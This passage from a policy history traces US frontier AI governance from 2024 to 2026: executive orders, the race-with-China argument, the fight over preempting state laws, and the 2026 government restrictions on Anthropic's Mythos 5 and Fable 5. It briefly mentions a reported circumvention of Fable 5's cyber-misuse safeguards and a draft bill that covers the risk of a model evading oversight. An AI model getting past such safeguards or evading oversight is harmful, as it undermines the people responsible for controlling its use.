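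The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, was disappointed. Its *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* warned that leaving the details to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to be useful. The institute recommended that the most advanced general-purpose systems be assessed, audited and licensed before release and monitored afterwards. Altman had asked the Senate for much the same thing a year earlier.

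### Why none of it became law

Congress never voted on whether to license frontier AI, so there is no roll call of who opposed it. The simplest explanation is that most of the proposals were never bills. Schumer had promised "years of work in a matter of months", but he and his colleagues took eleven months to produce a roadmap that sent the work back to committees. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had anticipated the difficulty at the May 2023 hearing, when he remarked that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

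Senators who wanted rules also disagreed about which ones. Graham wanted an agency, while Hawley distrusted agencies and preferred lawsuits, though he later backed a framework that included both. Even a proposal they agreed on would have needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and a majority in the Republican-controlled House.

Competition with China probably mattered too, because senators could cite it against licensing almost as easily as against a pause. Romney and his co-sponsors evidently knew this, since they named their bill for American dominance and wrote into it that the domestic industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

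The November 2024 elections hurt the prospects of the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which was milder than the bill. Romney introduced the bill anyway on 19 December, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills lists no action on it other than its introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Romney retired.

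## The Trump administration makes winning the race its policy, 2025

In the eight months after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, his administration set out its AI policy in two executive orders, a speech in Paris, a plan and an address to the United Nations. These contain an argument about a race, chiefly with China, but no proposal to pause or cap frontier development and no reasoned rejection of one. Trump was still relying on the race argument when he refused a slowdown in September 2026.

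### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg), according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to collect reports on large training runs.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance", and gave national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the reasons. It does not mention China, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the Biden order he had just revoked.

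Most of the text deals with undoing measures taken under Biden's order. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order, including safety measures, and to identify whatever might obstruct American dominance. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

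Trump was slower to replace Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, which stayed in force until he issued his own on 23 July 2025. Both presidents wanted more computing power in the United States, but they disagreed about whether the government should keep track of what companies trained with it.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy on 11 February 2025 at a summit in Paris, a follow-up to the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The way to win it, he said, was to build power plants and chip factories.

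Vance also argued, on grounds unrelated to China, that onerous regulation would protect the leading companies and paralyse a very promising technology. The point about protecting leading companies is a stronger objection to licensing than to a pause. Large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones, but a halt to training beyond some level would bind the leaders first and let smaller rivals catch up to that level.

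Vance said that the United States led in AI and that "our administration plans to keep it that way". The Daily Signal (2025) notes that he avoided naming China while accusing "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and spy on users. He also accused them of stealing AI to strengthen their military intelligence.

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer should show a technology is safe before using it. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

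### What the Action Plan provides

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on 23 July. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They begin by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it as it won the space race. Most of their recommendations are meant to speed up AI through fewer federal rules, quicker permits, more electricity and wider use in government. They also wanted to withhold some federal money from states with AI laws they considered burdensome, and Trump pursued that aim much further in an order that December.

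Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They asked CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, to test for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". They also asked it to check foreign models for backdoors and Chinese ones for Communist Party talking points. They conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and proposed that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme on explaining and controlling them.

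But the plan doesn't require companies to submit models for testing. It also sets no consequence for a bad result and gives the government no power to hold a model back. Biden's order also lacked that power, but it did require companies to share their own test results. Kratsios and his colleagues wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The Commerce Department set that principle aside eleven months later when it forced Anthropic's best models offline.

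The proposals on biology were stricter. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This rule would make it harder to act on a dangerous model's advice, but it would not restrict the model itself.

The plan's real restraints on AI development fall on other countries. The government was to explore features that reveal an advanced chip's location, to keep American chips out of "countries of concern", and to work with intelligence agencies to catch smuggling. It was also to extend export controls from the main chipmaking machines to their components. If allies sold China what American companies could not, Washington was to consider tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to some goods made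 abroad with American technology.

Some of these tools would also help enforce a reciprocal limit. Chips that reveal their location would help an inspector find large clusters, and under the plan intelligence agencies would separately collect information on foreign frontier projects. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted both for competition and did not suggest using them to enforce a limit.

America's AI Action Plan did not propose leaving international bodies, but it complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It called for American diplomats to argue inside these bodies for innovation and against "authoritarian influence". For export controls, it favored agreements among groups of willing countries over relying only on treaty bodies.

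The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the effort to counter China there, but criticised the plan for treating partner countries largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into line. China published its own plan the same month. According to Just Security, the Chinese plan promoted a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and avoided mentioning the United States.

The Action Plan contains nothing on halting or capping AI development. It sets no threshold of training compute, identifies no capability at which a developer should stop, and proposes no talks with Beijing. The closest it comes to a position is the remark that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which leaves open what might be appropriate later. The plan calls for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to private computing power for a national emergency, and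 for agencies to add AI failures to their incident plans. It makes no arrangement for getting companies to switch computers off or stop a training run, which the government might need if a frontier model were itself the emergency.

### Kratsios at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it. Kratsios gave the American response at the Security Council on 24 September, saying the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) includes an automatic transcript, which garbles one phrase that the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* gives correctly.

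He also listed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", among the ideological fixations he said endanger progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* observes that the two positions are connected, because a government that doubts the largest risks sees little need for global rules to contain them.

Kratsios said a better path lay in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations, so he did not reject all cooperation between states. A deal between the United States and China would, in principle, be consistent with that position.

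China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the United Nations to play the central role that Kratsios refused it. He asked major powers to prevent an arms race in military AI, but did not offer to slow China's AI development. He also objected to technological barriers, a fairly clear reference to the American chip controls.

Axios (2025) warned that the American position may leave the United States outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters, if they come. In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States still "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration alongside China and more than 80 other countries, MeriTalk reports. The declaration is nonbinding and favours voluntary measures led by industry.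 The decision to sign suggests that the administration objected more to outside control than to joining China in a declaration.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably".

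The new statement set conditions for lifting the ban instead of the letter's six-month limit, and it would have allowed existing models and much current work to continue. It amounted to a cap on capability, but it did not specify how close to superintelligence a developer could come.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with Susan Rice, who had served Obama and Biden, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, so the White House could not easily have dismissed all the signatories as political opponents.

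Neither the administration nor any federal agency appears to have answered the October statement publicly. The best guide to how the administration might have answered is a remark from the week before, when Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to obtain rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want AI to go faster. Whatever its merits against Anthropic, the accusation would have been a poor answer to the October statement, since many signatories had no AI company to protect.

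### The race argument

Officials rarely set out the race argument in full. Sacks told an Amazon conference that Trump had directed his staff in his first week to win the AI race, and that "you can't just regulate your way" to winning it, according to The Daily Wire's *White House AI Czar Warns Against Regulation*. In October he called China "our main competition globally in this AI race", as Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports. Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

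1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. China will not stop.
3. If the United States slows down while China does not, it forfeits its lead.
4. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

The conclusion also holds only if losing the lead would be worse than whatever a slowdown might prevent, and officials usually leave that premise out.

The administration's best case for this policy is stronger than its slogans. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio said that because the United States is ahead, the risks in American models are likely to be "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. A country that gives up its lead loses that early warning and lets someone else decide how the strongest systems are used. Vance's list of censorship, surveillance and theft is a reason to worry about who that would be. Kratsios added that excessive regulation encourages centralisation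 and raises the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", and any authority able to stop AI development everywhere would have to be powerful.

The first premise has support from people who want more restraint. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, told the Security Council at the same September meeting that AI as capable as people could give a few countries or companies a strategic advantage on a global scale. But the Action Plan makes a weaker claim, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits", which need not be decisive. The space race is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and neither achievement settled the contest.

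The third premise depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. Estimates of the lead vary, but a pause shorter than the lead would shrink it, not necessarily end it. The administration's own complaints also weaken the premise a little. If rivals steal American AI, as Vance alleged, or free-ride on American innovation, as the Action Plan warns, then some Chinese progress depends on American progress. An American pause would then slow China too, though probably less than the United States, so the lead would still narrow.

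The unstated premise is the most contested. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats technological primacy as a national security imperative, it can oppose any slowing as strategically dangerous. It then judges safety by whether the United States is ahead and gives little weight to the dangers of the technology itself. Russia's representative told the Security Council that a race to outpace rivals without matching efforts on safety could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Russia trails both leaders and has an obvious interest in their slowing down, but that does not weaken the argument that winning is worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built.

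The early-warning argument also has a gap. A warning is useful to a government that can act on it, but the Action Plan provides for little action beyond further testing and research.

Even with these doubts, the argument against a unilateral pause is fairly strong. If the United States halted development for a year or two and asked nothing of China, a determined rival would have time to catch up, and the United States would have no assurance that the world was any safer. Someone could still favour such a halt, but only if they believed that American laboratories pose a greater danger than losing ground does.

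### What the argument needs against a reciprocal pause

The third premise includes the condition "while China does not", which a reciprocal pause would remove. The second premise, "China will not stop", is plausible if it means that China would continue after the United States stopped alone. But it rules out a reciprocal pause only if it means that China would refuse a joint halt, or would agree to one and break it. Neither government publicly proposed a joint halt to the other in 2025, so no one had tested whether China would refuse.

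The argument's extra premises concern the second possibility, cheating. Suppose that stopping together would leave the United States better off than racing by an amount B, while stopping as China secretly continued would leave it worse off than racing by an amount L. If q is the chance that China cheats successfully, the pause is worth accepting when (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L, or equivalently when q is less than B / (B + L). For example, if the loss from successful cheating would be nine times the gain from an honest pause, the United States should accept only if the chance of such cheating is below 10%.

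A belief in decisive advantage makes L large. Distrust of China and a lack of means to check compliance both make q large. Good verification would lower q and would probably lower L too, because a country caught cheating early would have gained little and the United States could resume training. Bengio told the Security Council that any agreement would have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for verification. That work was unfinished in 2025, which gave the administration a respectable reason to be cautious but also a reason to fund the research.

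Kratsios's distrust of global bodies counts against a reciprocal pause only if such a body would have to run it. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1972 interim agreement on missiles largely with their own satellites rather than through the United Nations. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that Washington and Beijing disagree about the role of the United Nations and lists steps the two could take directly. One is an official dialogue on military AI, building on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Such a dialogue would fall far short of a pause, but it would avoid the institutions Kratsios objected to.

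B is probably the harder obstacle. A government that regards existential risk as an ideological fixation, and expects to win the race, has little to gain from stopping even if China stops too. For such a government B may be zero or negative, and then no inspection system would make the deal attractive. Bengio advised the Security Council to plan for losing control of AI even if the probability is small. Anyone who accepts that advice has a reason to think B is positive, and can then argue with the administration about q.

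## The fight over overriding state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration used its argument about the AI race against American states as well as against the United Nations. California and New York both imposed duties on frontier developers in 2025, while Congress imposed none. Trump and his allies in Congress tried several times to override such laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The fight was partly over which government could limit AI development, and it shaped later federal safety bills.

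### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says this freeze would have been unprecedented because it displaced such a broad category of state law without replacing it.

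Republicans chose this bill because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. That meant they didn't have to offer federal safety rules in return for Democratic votes. But they needed nearly every Republican senator, and some objected. Axios (2025) reports that these senators valued their states' existing AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

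Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to win support with a softer version of the freeze on state AI laws. It would only have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Supporters renamed the freeze a "temporary pause", added an exception for laws that do not single out AI, and at one stage cut it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. She told MeriTalk that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state ones.

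On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, adopting an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Opposition to the freeze was weaker than the tally suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal after his deal collapsed. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. Trump signed it on 4 July.

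Few of the reasons senators gave concerned frontier AI. Blackburn worried about children and musicians. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentions robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and hopes for a federal framework that "accelerates" American leadership. A senator could agree with both of them and still oppose any pause in AI development.

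### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order.

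New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical transparency requirements, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write more detailed rules. Illinois has since passed a third law, which adds independent audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

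Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act caps development. A company can train a model of any size as long as it publishes the required documents and reports incidents, and it writes its own safety framework. Bullock, who studies AI law at LawAI, notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory and general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Like any fixed compute threshold, the one in SB 53 can miss frontier models, and some of those in 2026 do not exceed it.

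These laws are modest but binding. After Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal rule required frontier developers to publish or report anything comparable.

### The defence bill and the December order

Congressional Republicans tried again on 20 November 2025, this time seeking to add preemption to the must-pass annual defence bill. Unlike the budget bill, this one was open to a filibuster, so they needed the votes of at least seven Democratic senators. LawAI assessed the attempt before Republicans had published a text and thought it was unlikely to succeed. It concluded that any new freeze would have a realistic chance only if it came with some substantive federal AI policy. Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

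On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Trump therefore told federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways.

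| Means | What Trump ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The attorney general creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | The task force began on 9 January 2026 |
| A list of "onerous" state laws | The Commerce Department publishes it by 11 March 2026 | No list by 24 April |
| Federal money | The Commerce Department denies some broadband funds to states on the list, and other agencies consider similar conditions for their grants | No announced broadband rule by 24 April |
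| A federal disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers one that would override state rules | The deadline runs from publication of the list |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when it overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | A proposed statement, with comments due by 31 July |

Several of these measures depended on the Commerce Department's list. Because the department missed its deadline, the FCC's own deadline did not start running, and the broadband rule had no states to apply to. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the delays were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. When Baker Botts, a law firm, reviewed the task force's progress, the task force had filed no lawsuits of its own, partly because it was also expecting referrals from the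 list.

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department moved to intervene in xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. By July the Colorado legislature had repealed the provision, Stateline reports. In a separate case, a federal court had refused to block a California law on disclosing training data while xAI's suit went on, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

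The FTC's proposal also concerned models' answers to users. Arnold & Porter (2026) summarises it as a plan to pursue companies that distort their systems' answers toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The FCC's disclosure standard was more likely to threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those laws mostly require disclosure. Trump had also told the Commerce Department to list any state law that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

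### The White House framework

Trump's order also called for a recommendation to Congress, which the White House (2026) published on 20 March. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. Under the proposal, states could keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, because the White House considered it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.

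The same document recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields, and national security agencies would have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. Adopting both recommendations would have taken away states' power to limit training runs without giving it to a new federal regulator.

The White House would have left states one indirect way to restrain AI development, which was their zoning power over where companies can put data centres. A state that refuses permission for data centres limits the computing power within its borders, although a developer can usually build elsewhere.

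### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She said she agreed because of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks.

On 4 June they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could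 enforce the new federal standards.

In exchange, federal law would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers would have to report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

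CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would get $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors and write rules for their work. Bullock considers this a large improvement on the state laws. Under the Illinois law, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal agency that can revoke an auditor's licence could stop that. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but thought Congress should not pass it as written.

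One of his objections was to the weak enforcement. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safeguards inadequate. The draft did not cap training and gave no clear power to block a release.

Bullock objected mainly to the preemption. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is unclear how judges would read it. Bullock expects them to consider a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their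 models. The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister was less worried and considered the preemption narrow and temporary, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum.

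### One national rule or many

Trump's order gives two common arguments for a single national rule. Fifty sets of requirements are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and one state's law can end up governing companies in all the others. The first argument is weak against frontier laws. SB 53 and the Great American AI Act both place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes ordinary start-ups. The three state laws are also so similar that a company complying with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others.

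A better argument rests on what only the federal government can do. Bullock points out that it has far more expertise and money than any state, and that serious national security work will fall to it anyway. Building the necessary skill takes years, so the government should start early. Even LawAI, which opposed the 2025 freeze, accepts that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, because development is largely a matter of interstate commerce.

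The case against overriding state AI laws starts with how Congress handled earlier technologies. Americans began using electricity at home in the 1880s. Cities regulated the industry first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress did not divide the work between the federal government and the states until 1935. In 1978, Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes but left in place their laws on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning. In LawAI's examples, Congress overrode state laws only after it had decided how to regulate the technology at the federal level. On this view, nobody could have divided the work sensibly a few years after the technology appeared.

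AI is moving much faster than electricity did, so Congress can hardly take fifty years to act. LawAI also concedes that early state rules could be hard to undo once companies have adapted to them. But the speed of AI development is also a reason not to freeze state regulation for long. A law that barred states from regulating development until 2029 would hold them to a judgement Congress made in 2026, when it knew little about what the models of 2028 would be able to do. Bullock fears that the 2026 framework might become permanent because federal laws are so hard to pass.

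On balance, the case for federal rules on frontier development is strong, but it doesn't support blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them, as the 2025 freeze would have done. A federal minimum that states may exceed would provide most of the expertise Bullock wants, but not the uniformity that matters more to the companies.

### What preemption would do to a pause

The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from imposing a pause or cap, because a state limit on training runs would be one of the clearest examples of a law "specifically regulating the development" of AI. The Act would have given the federal government information about frontier models, but no clear power to impose a limit itself.

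No state has enacted a pause or cap on frontier AI development, and if one did, developers could move their training to another state. The Constitution also forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, so California could not offer China a reciprocal pause on its own. States matter more because they put pressure on Congress and write provisions it can reuse. Obernolte and Trahan took some of their transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

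State legislatures became the main source of binding rules because they can pass the kinds of laws that stall in Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A week later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties, who evidently did not think the state laws they enforce were enough, urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

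Federal safety rules became tied to preemption because neither side could get 60 votes alone. Obernolte and the White House wanted to override state AI laws, while Democrats such as Trahan wanted duties for developers. Lawmakers kept this compromise after the June draft was criticized. In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September also combined new federal powers with an override of state laws.

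Both parties were divided over overriding state AI laws. Blackburn and other Republicans defended their states' laws against their party's leaders, while Trahan and two other Democrats accepted an override that most of their party rejected. They disagreed over who should regulate AI and what Congress should get in return for overriding state laws.

By December 2026, three frontier AI bills were before Congress or in draft, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats had won control of Congress starting in January, which gave them less reason to accept preemption in exchange for safety rules. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of a president who had asked for preemption.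 Only one of the three bills had a Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

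## Washington begins to hold back individual models, spring and summer 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. By the end of June, the administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and was vetting the first customers for an OpenAI model. Most officials still disliked regulation, but the newest models had made them afraid of cyberattacks.

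### What Mythos changed

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it only to a small group of companies. Someone who finds a vulnerability can fix it or use it to break in, so the model was useful to both defenders and attackers.

That month Vice President Vance held a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, he was alarmed that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, because local governments weren't equipped to handle attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, he had made dismissive remarks about AI safety.

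The White House then asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organisations. Anthropic had planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the additional companies and the government. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and other officials were now helping agencies get around that designation.

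Not everyone in Trump's circle shared the alarm. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as AI adviser, complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", which he thought it wasn't as long as people used AI tools to strengthen their defences. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the coming oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and allies of the administration protested that such oversight would slow the companies down.

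OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so officials could not treat the problem as Anthropic's alone. Some officials wanted to give the government first access to new models without giving it the power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

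Trump was expected to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had privately complained that the work was going too slowly (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*).

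### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and most of it deals with defending computer networks. Section 3 concerns the release of new models.

Trump's order applies to "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to define the term by developing a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director and others. Biden's order had used training compute as its main threshold. Trump's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would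 not make a model covered.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model in development was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. The general public might wait considerably longer, because the 30 days come before the release to partners.

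Section 3 ends with an assurance that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system, but section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

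The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the order and that week's presidential memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance".

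### The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off access for all users.

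Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It said the letter gave no specific details, and that other models already on the market could find the same flaws. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

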